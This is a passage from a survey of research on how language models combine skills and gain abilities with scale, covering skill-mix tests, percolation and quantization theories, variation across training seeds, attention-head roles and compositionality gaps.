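In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied mixing by building a large family of tasks, each combining a few modules from a fixed set. They trained ordinary neural networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. Networks did better on new combinations when they were larger or trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, as it must for the counting argument to hold. But the training tasks had to include every module and could not keep any group of modules entirely separate from the others.

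More data doesn't help much if it repeats the same combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the accuracy of vision models dropped by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations of concepts. A greater variety of combinations improved the results, but more examples of familiar ones did not solve the problem. A scaling law based only on the quantity of data doesn't account for this difference.

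The theory defines competence on texts from the same distribution as the training texts. It therefore makes no prediction about unfamiliar kinds of text, or about how well a model writes, as opposed to how well it answers questions.

### Asking models to combine skills

Yu and colleagues' main experiment avoids that last limit by requiring models to write. They collected 101 skills that have entries or listings in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics. In each test, a model receives a random topic and $k$ random skills, and must write at most $k-1$ sentences about the topic that use all the skills. For instance, it might have to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P, then Q; P; therefore Q". When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

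GPT-4 graded the answers on skills, topic, length and whether the text made sense. The table gives the share of combinations for which the best of three answers got full marks. Yu and colleagues stopped testing a model once its score was very low.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
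| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

The cleanest comparison of sizes is between the three LLaMA-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and share the same training data. The larger ones did better with two skills, as the theory predicts. With three or more, all three did so badly that the differences mean little. These results therefore can't show whether the number of skills a model can combine doubles at the predicted rate, especially since only the number of parameters changed. Across model families, a larger model isn't always better. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, got full marks on 27% of pairs of skills, about the same as the largest LLaMA-2.

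GPT-4's decline is close to what independent errors would produce. With six skills, its best answers earned 84% of the skill points on average. If errors were independent, about 35% of answers ($0.84^6$) would earn every skill point, and 29% got full marks.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of these successful combinations were new. They removed common skills and gave no points for answers that named a skill instead of using it, which reduced GPT-4's score to 12% for five skills and 8% for six. They calculated from the frequency of the skills and topics in a public training corpus that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill combinations would appear there. If so, at least two fifths of GPT-4's successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, were new.

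GPT-4's training data are secret, and a larger corpus would contain more combinations. A later estimate is that a corpus of two trillion tokens would contain 11% of five-skill combinations, which nearly eliminates the margin. The six-skill result is much safer, because the corpus would have to be about 80 times as large to account for it. Both estimates assume that skills occur independently, even in groups of five or six.

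### Learning to combine without growing

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, gave small models further training in combining skills. GPT-4 wrote short texts for this training, and the researchers kept 13,957 that used one, two or three skills correctly. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of other kinds of skills, such as logic and reasoning, which had appeared in the training texts only one at a time.

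| Model and extra training | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, none | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, up to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, single skills | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, up to three skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

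After training on single skills, Mistral succeeded with 97% of them. If success rates multiplied, it would have succeeded with 91% of groups of three, but it succeeded with only 20%. The length limit explains some of the gap, because fitting three skills into two sentences is hard even for a writer who has mastered all three. Still, training on combinations helped far more than training on single skills, and it also helped the models combine skills they had not been trained to combine.

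The extra training also helped with larger groups of skills than any it included. Zhao and colleagues point out that both results go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only skills that appear in the training texts, in groups no larger than those texts contain. They suggest that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. However, the models' original training presumably included many texts that use four or five skills, so the extra practice may have made an existing ability easier to use.

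One comparison supports the prediction that texts with more skills teach more. LLaMA-2 trained on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills succeeded at 1% of groups of four skills drawn from the full set. When trained on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills, it succeeded at 11%. The researchers repeated part of the grading with Claude 3 Opus, in case GPT-4 favoured models trained on its own writing, and found the same pattern. They did not repeat the training runs because of the cost.

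### Pairs of mathematical skills

Mathematical questions have definite answers, so grading them avoids some of the problems of grading prose. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) describes MATH², a set of 210 questions that each need two different skills, such as calculating areas and recognising prime numbers. AI models drafted the questions from random pairs of skills in an existing test, MATH, and people checked and revised them. If a model's success rate on MATH is $X$ and its errors on the two skills are independent, its success rate on the new questions would be about $X^2$.

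| Model | MATH | Predicted for MATH² | Actual on MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73% | 53% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 49% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 39% | 40% |
| MetaMath 70B | 23% | 5% | 2% |

The fit is surprisingly good, but people had selected and revised the questions partly to make them harder for models, and a different degree of revision would have moved the results away from the square. Many MATH questions also already require more than one skill. The most interesting exception is the small DeepSeek model, which learned to reason at length before answering and scored 10 points higher than predicted. Such training may improve a model's ability to combine skills, or it may help the model notice mistakes. All these models are well behind current ones.

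Liu and colleagues tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at intervals during training, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task is to turn "run" into "running" and then put it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task reached a set level of accuracy no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it reached that level before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. This mostly fits a theory in which competence at pairs lags behind competence at single skills. The exceptions show that a model can sometimes do the composite task without first being good at both parts as the researchers defined them. Accuracy on some composite tasks that involved reversing a word stayed near zero throughout training.

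### Thresholds instead of gradual growth

In Arora and Goyal's theory, the size of the groups of skills a model can handle grows steadily as loss falls. A related family of theories predicts sudden change. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) also links texts to random skills, but adds the rule that a learner acquires a skill from a text only if it already has all the other skills the text needs.

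Suppose one text needs only skill A, another needs A and B, and a third needs B and C. The learner gets A from the first text, uses it to learn B from the second, and then uses B to learn C from the third. Without the first text, it would learn nothing. Certain error-correcting codes repair damaged messages in the same way, with each recovered symbol helping to recover others.

Let $c$ be the average number of skills per text, $R$ the number of training texts per skill, and $q$ the share of skills still unlearned when the process stops. Liao and colleagues' equations reduce to

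$$q = e^{-cR\,e^{-cq}}.$$

The inner exponential, $e^{-cq}$, is the chance that a text contains no other unlearned skill. When texts contain four skills on average, the learner acquires 22% of the skills before the process stops if there are 1.4 texts per skill, and more than 99% if there are 1.5. This increase in texts reduces the share of new texts the learner fails to understand from 96% to about 1%.

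This threshold depends on the amount of text per skill, while Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by the size of the model. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, connect the two. In their model, a larger network can hold more concepts, and concepts make skills available. The network learns the concepts from texts using Liao and colleagues' procedure. Two skills become linked once they have occurred together often enough in training, through different concepts. Nayak and Varshney also assume that if skill A is linked to B, and B to C, the network can combine A with C.

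Whether a model can combine most of its skills then depends on whether the links join them into one large network. A standard result about random graphs gives the share $\gamma$ of skills in the largest connected group:

$$\gamma = 1-e^{-d\gamma},$$

where $d$ is the average number of links per skill. Below one link per skill, $\gamma$ is practically zero. Above it, a connected group appears that contains a substantial share of all skills. A task that needs $m$ skills succeeds at least when all of them belong to this group, which has probability $\gamma^m$.

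| Average links per skill | Skills in the largest group | Minimum success with four skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

The ability to combine skills appears at a threshold and then improves gradually as links accumulate. Nayak and Varshney calculate steeper curves, because in their model most links at a given level of difficulty form at about the same model size. Advanced skills also need simpler ones first. Performance rises smoothly on a task that draws on skills of widely varying difficulty, because the separate jumps merge. If the skills fall into distinct levels of difficulty, performance rises, levels off and rises again, so a plateau may precede another jump.

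The theory is hard to refute because a suitable mix of skill levels can produce a jump, a smooth curve or a plateau. Nayak and Varshney derive the rule that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Arora and Goyal have to assume it through the scaling law. But Nayak and Varshney chose the number of skill levels and the links required at each level for a numerical illustration, rather than measuring them in a language model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends the framework to the computation models use while answering.

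The threshold account also assumes more about the parts, namely that the model always combines the necessary skills successfully once a chain of links connects them, much as Spera's rules always fire when their preconditions hold. Zhao and colleagues' results support such chains only loosely. Practice with groups of two and three skills carried over to groups of four, but even the better model succeeded only 26% of the time. Arora and Goyal's average success rates describe this partial competence more naturally.

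The two theories make different predictions for a series of models that differ only in scale. Under Arora and Goyal's theory, the size of the groups of skills that most models can handle should double each time the excess loss halves. Under Nayak and Varshney's, groups of two, four and eight should become manageable at almost the same model size, once nearly all skills at some level of difficulty are connected. The LLaMA-2 models can't show which prediction is right, because even the largest failed at nearly every group of three.

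## How new abilities form inside a network during training

Arora and Goyal start from the smooth fall in loss and calculate what it implies for skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) do the reverse in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, deriving the smooth fall from skills that a network gains one at a time. They proposed the model to explain how total loss can improve so predictably when individual abilities often appear abruptly.

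### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

The model rests on three assumptions. What a network can learn comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a procedure, and a network either has a quantum or lacks it. Networks gain quanta in order of usefulness. And usefulness falls off as a power law, so the $k$-th quantum matters for a share

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

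of all predictions. The number $\alpha$ sets how steeply usefulness falls, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose the loss on a prediction is $b$ while the network lacks the quantum it needs, and $a$ afterwards. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

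The sum is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives the power law on the right.

With $\alpha = 1$, the first quantum matters for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The table shows how the reducible loss, the part above $a$, shrinks.

| Quanta learned | Reducible loss remaining | Cut made by the latest quantum |
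|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

The last column gives each cut as a share of what was left just before it, which is roughly $\alpha/n$. The thousandth cut is therefore too small to see on a chart of average loss. But the loss still drops from $b$ to $a$ in a single step for the one prediction in 1.6 million that depends on the thousandth quantum.

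If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size $N$, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The loss falls more slowly with data, as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, if a network must see each quantum in use a fixed number of times, because rarer quanta then require more text. Hoffmann and colleagues' size exponent of 0.34 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to their 0.28. But Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected size exponent of 0.35 would imply 0.26, well below their data exponent of 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model in which the training time for $n$ skills grows only in proportion to $n$. This model predicts equal exponents for size and training time, which fits the corrected figures better.

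Michaud and colleagues tested their model on 500 artificial tasks. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 random bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The tasks' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the model's mechanism can work, though the data were built to satisfy its assumptions. Even here, the exponent for training time was about 0.45, not the predicted 0.29.

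The results are less clear for real text. The researchers examined Pythia, an open family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved across several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens need several quanta, but a gradual process would produce the same result. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

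A more specific weakness is that the model treats quanta as independent, so only frequency determines when a network learns each one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested what happens when one task builds on others. The large task was to find whether 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, and each of four smaller tasks was to do the same for four of those bits. When the training data included the smaller tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the large one. Without them, none of 40 did, even after two billion examples. The task is contrived, as they acknowledge, but the result shows that frequency may be a poor predictor of when a network will learn a skill that depends on others.

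### The same ability at different moments

An apparent jump can also be an accident of a single training run, and only repeated runs can rule that out. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Each version has its own seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training text. They saved up to 154 checkpoints, or copies of the network, during each run.

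In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched these runs for the moment an ability appears. In their repetition task, the text contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model must supply. They counted the ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

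At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the task, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Baherwani and colleagues found the same trends when they tested models on completing a word seen earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jumps, because the probability of the right token also rose abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints.

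To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns, the shares of attention that each head gives to earlier tokens, from the first checkpoint with the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. They ran the same text through both checkpoints, replaced the earlier one's patterns one head at a time without changing its weights, and ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right token. Imposing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the remaining processing once its heads attended to the right positions.

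This is good evidence that attention patterns were the last obstacle, though it probably overstates the importance of the 16 heads, since the researchers chose them by their effect on the example being tested. The later patterns may also reflect improvements elsewhere in the network. The most important heads also vary between examples. In the 410-million-parameter runs, two examples of the repetition task shared about six of their top 16 heads on average, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance.

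The repetition task needs two kinds of head. Suppose the text is "K T R K T", so the next token should be R. A previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token before it, which marks the R as coming after a T. At the final T, a copy head finds that mark and raises the probability of R. Neither head is much use for this task alone, because the copy head needs the mark and the mark affects the answer only through the copy head. This may be one reason why the ability appears suddenly. The dependence also limits the method of testing heads one at a time, because a head will seem unimportant if another head it depends on isn't working yet.

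Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to compare with a network's, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In their linear-map task, a network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. A 16-row table lists the inputs that determine each output. The average loss fell in sudden drops, and each drop came from learning one row. At one drop they examined closely, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the inputs in that row. Networks with different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

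The researchers then raised the heads' attention scores for the right inputs. The plateaus disappeared, and the network learned the task almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this change but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, so it makes sense that finding the right ones is the hard part.

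Adding heads helped consistently. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one finds it. If each head had a 5% chance of finding it in some period of training, at least one of eight heads would succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 would succeed 81% of the time. This would explain why larger models learn sooner, and it doesn't require any particular head to succeed. But adding layers made the linear-map task harder, so size isn't always an advantage. The Pythia models are very small by current standards, and the abilities tested are elementary.

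### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Ten runs per model size are enough to show that luck matters, but too few to show how the results are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

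As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. If five model sizes have success chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, someone who trains one model of each size will see the first success at the second size 27% of the time, at the third 32% of the time and at the fourth 22% of the time. Each series would seem to show a threshold, but its position would depend partly on luck. Chance could also have shifted the thresholds that Wei and colleagues read from single series of models.

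The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Single-layer networks did perfectly on familiar lengths but never generalised to longer problems, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the addition networks had three layers or two heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The minimum size for an ability can therefore be much smaller than the size at which a single series of models seems to acquire it.

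Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues took models from the open Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture of data. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero, while others scored 25% or more. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Random guessing gives 25%, so the split mainly shows whether a model answers in the required format, and less about what it knows.

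A network that fails a test may have learned a different rule from the intended one. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule used the structure of the sentence, as English does, and the other used only the order of the words. On new sentences that distinguished the rules, most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Networks with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. The larger networks were more consistent, but their size did not determine which rule they learned.

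### How scattered facts connect

Heads that search for patterns can explain why an ability appears suddenly, but not how its timing depends on what there is to learn. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, predicts this relationship for one kind of ability, recognising valid combinations that never appeared in training. Its definition of "emergent" is narrower than that of Wei and colleagues, requiring several tasks to improve suddenly at the same time as the model learns a regularity in the data that those tasks share.

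Researchers trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" and "lawyer", and 18,000 properties. Each entity and property belonged to one of ten classes, and only entities and properties from the same class could go together. The training data contained only some of the valid pairs. Suppose it included sentences about men walking, lawyers walking and men being tall. Walking links lawyers to men, so the model can infer that lawyers can be tall even if that pair is missing from the data.

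The facts form a graph in which each observed pair links an entity to a property. At first, few new pairs can be inferred from the observed ones. As links accumulate, small clusters merge into one large connected group, as in Nayak and Varshney's theory. This change is called percolation, by analogy with water flowing along a connected path through porous rock.

The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let $|E|$ be the number of entities, $|K|$ the number of properties and $p$ the chance that any given pair is linked. An entity has about $p|K|$ properties, and each of these belongs to about $p|E|$ entities, so two steps through the graph lead to about $p^2|E||K|$ other entities. If this number is below one, the spread soon dies out. If it is above one, the spread can reach much of the graph. The threshold is therefore

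$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}},$$

which corresponds to about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ observed pairs. If the number of properties quadruples, the model should need twice as much training to reach the transition.

In the experiment, the model learned grammar within about 100 steps and the rules for verbs after about 1,000. Later, its success rate at matching entities with descriptive properties began to rise a second time, reaching 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorising pairs could have achieved at most 20%. When they changed the number of descriptive properties, the timing of this second rise shifted in proportion to the square root of that number, as predicted.

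The theory predicts how the transition shifts better than it predicts when the transition happens. Within one class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, a random graph would connect once about 0.25% of the possible pairs were linked, but Lubana and colleagues estimate that the model could have memorised up to 15% of them before it began to generalise. For reasons that remain unexplained, the ability to put scrambled descriptive sentences back in order appeared after a time proportional to $|K|^{1.5}$, where $|K|$ is the number of properties, so four times as many properties would delay it eightfold.

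Unlike Nayak and Varshney, Lubana and colleagues tested their prediction on a trained network. The graph connects if the data contains enough pairs overall, and no particular pair is required. The model must still follow the links, and it apparently often doesn't, since it succeeded about a third of the time.

### Whether heads and neurons have fixed roles

The maxim from engineering assumes that a component has some property to keep. A trained network's weights stay the same while it runs, so a head given the same inputs always produces the same outputs. In this sense, the head keeps its properties as reliably as the coil keeps its inductance, but its contribution to an ability is not necessarily fixed in the same way.

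A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart on a plane whose axes are the neurons' activity levels. This works reasonably well if the features rarely occur together. But the activity of one neuron doesn't identify a feature, and removing the neuron affects several features.

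Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark removed neurons to look for skills localised in particular parts of a network. In networks trained on two groups of artificial tasks, they removed the neurons that mattered least for one group and retrained briefly. Some ability at the other group often survived, though how much depended on the random seed. They then removed components from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. After moderate retraining, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. They did not find a separate set of "Python neurons", but their method of estimating importance was simple, and a better one might find a clearer division.

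Heads can also compensate for one another. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Suppose a head directly adds two points to the score of the right answer, but removing it makes later heads add 1.5 points more. Removing the head then lowers the score by only half a point. McGrath and colleagues found that these two measures of importance, direct contribution and the effect of removal, agreed much less than one would expect.

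Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this backup effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Many heads in later layers had backup, but it was imperfect. Whole layers may be dispensable for some tasks. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, disabled all eight heads in one layer of a small network that continues damaged number sequences, and the network's accuracy stayed close to normal on average.

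Roles also vary between networks. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models repeatedly from different seeds and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run. In one model with eight layers, the average similarity of attention patterns was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Using the best match for each head raises these averages. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more consistent across runs, though comparing it required a different measure of similarity.

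Bali and colleagues also found that a training method that keeps weights small made the heads of deeper models more alike from run to run but hardly changed the quality of the models' predictions. Networks can therefore perform about as well whether or not their heads take on repeatable roles.

### What repeats from run to run

The patterns that repeat across training runs are mostly statistical. In van der Wal and colleagues' ten runs per model size, average test scores were generally consistent, but on individual questions, two runs of the same model agreed only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models tend to learn repetition earlier, but could not predict when a given run would learn it or which attention heads it would use. In Zhao, Qin and colleagues' experiments, the training loss formed a single smooth cluster across runs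 even when exam performance split into groups.

An explanation of how abilities grow with scale therefore does not need a guarantee about any head, neuron or run, if it accounts for how the chance that an ability appears changes. This chance is difficult to measure. If an ability appears in ten out of ten runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford a second full run, so they see one outcome from a distribution whose shape researchers know only from much smaller networks.

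## Whether skill at the parts carries over to the whole

A model with two abilities may still fail at a task that needs both. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model solves every part of a composite task separately but fails the whole. Suppose a model can state that people mop tiled floors but not carpets, and can multiply 3.5 by 4. If it gives the wrong answer when asked how many square metres of a particular home need mopping, the question counts towards the gap.

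Researchers measure the gap in two ways. Press and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023, counted such cases directly. Others subtract the success rate on the whole from the rate at which the model gets all the parts right. Let $B$ mean that the model gets both parts right separately, and $W$ that it gets the whole right. Then

$$P(B \text{ and not } W) = \big[P(B)-P(W)\big] + P(W \text{ and not } B).$$

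The left side is the direct count, and the bracket is the subtraction. It gives a smaller figure than the direct count whenever a model gets some wholes right despite missing one of their parts.

The direct count has the opposite fault, because it includes chance failures. Suppose a model gets each part right 90% of the time, both alone and within the whole, and its errors are independent. It then gets both parts right separately 81% of the time, and the whole right 81% of the time. Combining the parts causes no extra errors, but the direct count still gives a gap of 0.81 × 0.19, or about 15%.

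### Both steps right and the whole wrong

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 260 handwritten questions that each need one common-sense choice and one arithmetic operation. In one question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the task is to work out how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical items must go there. The common-sense part is to identify the electrical items. In the arithmetic part, the drill, cords and leaf blower are already identified, and the task is to find how many items there are in total.

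Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open models on 180 of the questions and described 16 of the more recent models in detail. On average, these 16 solved both parts separately for 80% of the questions but solved only 51% of the composite questions, a gap of 29 points. In about three quarters of the failures, the model had solved both parts, so the share of all questions where a model solved both parts but failed the composite was higher than the gap, at roughly 35%.

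| | Both parts right separately | Whole right |
|---|---|---|
| Six models with up to 8 billion parameters | 66% | 33% |
| Ten models with 14 billion or more | 88% | 62% |
| People without specialist training | 79% | 83% |

The larger models were much better at both the parts and the wholes, but the gap between the two shrank only from 33 to 26 points. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, had gaps as large as the other models did.

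People showed no gap, but different people answered the parts and the whole of each question. This probably lowered the rate at which both parts were right, which could have hidden a gap. But that rate could not have exceeded 84%, the human success rate on the common-sense parts, so the true human gap is unlikely to be more than about two points.

The gap seems to come from mixing common sense with arithmetic, since two-step problems don't generally produce one. The same 16 models had almost no gap on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions, where they got both parts right 53% of the time and the whole right 52%. On MultiArith, a set of two-step arithmetic problems, the gap was below one percentage point.

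Length could account for around a quarter of the gap, since average accuracy on the common-sense parts fell from 88% to 81% when Alazraki and colleagues padded them with the numbers from the full question. They suspect that mixed questions are rare in training data, and a statistical measure of how familiar a text is to a model supports this. In the two models whose neurons they examined, mixed questions used much the same neurons as arithmetic ones, but few of those used for common sense. Prompting the models to pose and answer sub-questions first cut the gap only from 29 points to 27.

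### How much of the gap is real

Grading mistakes can create an apparent gap between a model's skill at the parts and its skill at the whole. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found gaps on 33 to 48% of its families of maths problems, depending on the model. A review attributed 22 to 29% of these gaps to grading errors, such as software failing to read correct answers. Excluding those gaps lowered the range to 24 to 37% of families.

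The same study includes a clear case of failed composition. One model solved both parts of a problem in all eight attempts, but when given a plan for the whole problem and the correct answers to both parts, it failed all eight times. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded in six of eight attempts with the same help, so the problem was solvable.

Lucky answers to the parts also inflate the gap. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models on questions about facts tied to particular times, and counted a failure only if the model reliably knew each fact. Between 15 and 44% of the cases that would have passed an ordinary check did not pass this one, and the ordinary check overstated the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Most of the failures remained, however. When the prompt supplied the relevant facts, models answered every sub-question correctly in 21.8% of cases, and in 88.9% of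 those cases they still got the main question wrong.

Other tasks give much smaller figures. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions whose parts the model had answered correctly. The gap can also grow as a model improves, because a model that knows more of the parts has more chances to fail at combining them. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 8B was the most accurate model on composite multiple-choice questions, at 54.5%, but had a larger gap than smaller models.

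Telling a model to reason step by step does not reliably help. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this on four models that answer spoken questions. All four improved by 2 to 15 points on factual questions, but two got worse at maths.

### Training on parts and training on wholes

These tests compare finished models, so they can't show whether a developer should train on parts or on wholes. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. It used five data structures (ways of organising information so that a program can find and change it): arrays, binary search trees, Bloom filters, hash maps and heaps. All five support inserting and deleting items.

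An array, which is an ordered list, is the simplest of these data structures. A single operation might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composite task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1. The model must return the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3], and gets no credit for the lists in between.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on single operations and another on sequences. A program rewarded an answer only if the final result was right. Both copies trained for the same number of steps on structures of 5 to 10 items, with sequences of the same length. The tests went up to 30.

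Training on single operations often made the model better at single operations but helped little with sequences. Training on sequences made it much better at sequences, and it did about as well on single operations as when trained on them directly, or better. Two other models, OLMo-3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same asymmetry on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

He and colleagues compared three kinds of composite task, each with a difficulty that the one before lacks.

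A chain of insertions repeats one operation, and the model must stay accurate for many steps because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Training on single insertions produced small gains on these chains.

When the sequence mixes insertions and deletions, the model must apply each operation to a structure that the other has just changed. Training on single operations improved performance on these sequences little or not at all, and the trained model performed about as well as the untrained one as the number of switches rose.

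To test branching and merging, the researchers used segment trees. The model repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half, summarises the smallest pieces, and merges the summaries in pairs until one covers the whole list. Each merge needs two results, and the model may have written one of them much earlier. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the single operations, but the score of the version trained on those operations soon fell to almost zero on whole trees as the lists got longer. The version trained on whole trees did far better, though its score also fell sharply.

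The comparison is flawed because each sequence contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences practised more operations in the same number of training steps. This might explain some of its advantage on the chains, but hardly any of its advantage on the segment trees, where the models had almost nothing left to learn about the single operations.

The type of training also mattered. Models trained to imitate worked solutions did well on sequences of the lengths seen in training but much worse on longer ones, while models trained with reinforcement learning declined less. However, training on whole tasks did not teach models the component skills they lacked. A model trained on ordinary search trees improved only slightly on a two-dimensional version that requires a new operation, and training directly on that version helped much more.

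He and colleagues also tried a more practical task, in which a model answers requests by calling software functions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that needed a single call and another on 300 that needed several, and found the same asymmetry. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calls in these requests, such as looking up the weather in several cities, generally don't depend on each other's results. A model rewarded only for making one call may just have learned to stop after one.

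The main finding agrees with Zhao, Kaur and colleagues' experiment on writing, in which training on two or three skills at once helped small models far more than training on single skills. Neither study used a model close in capability to today's best.

### What accuracy at single steps can promise

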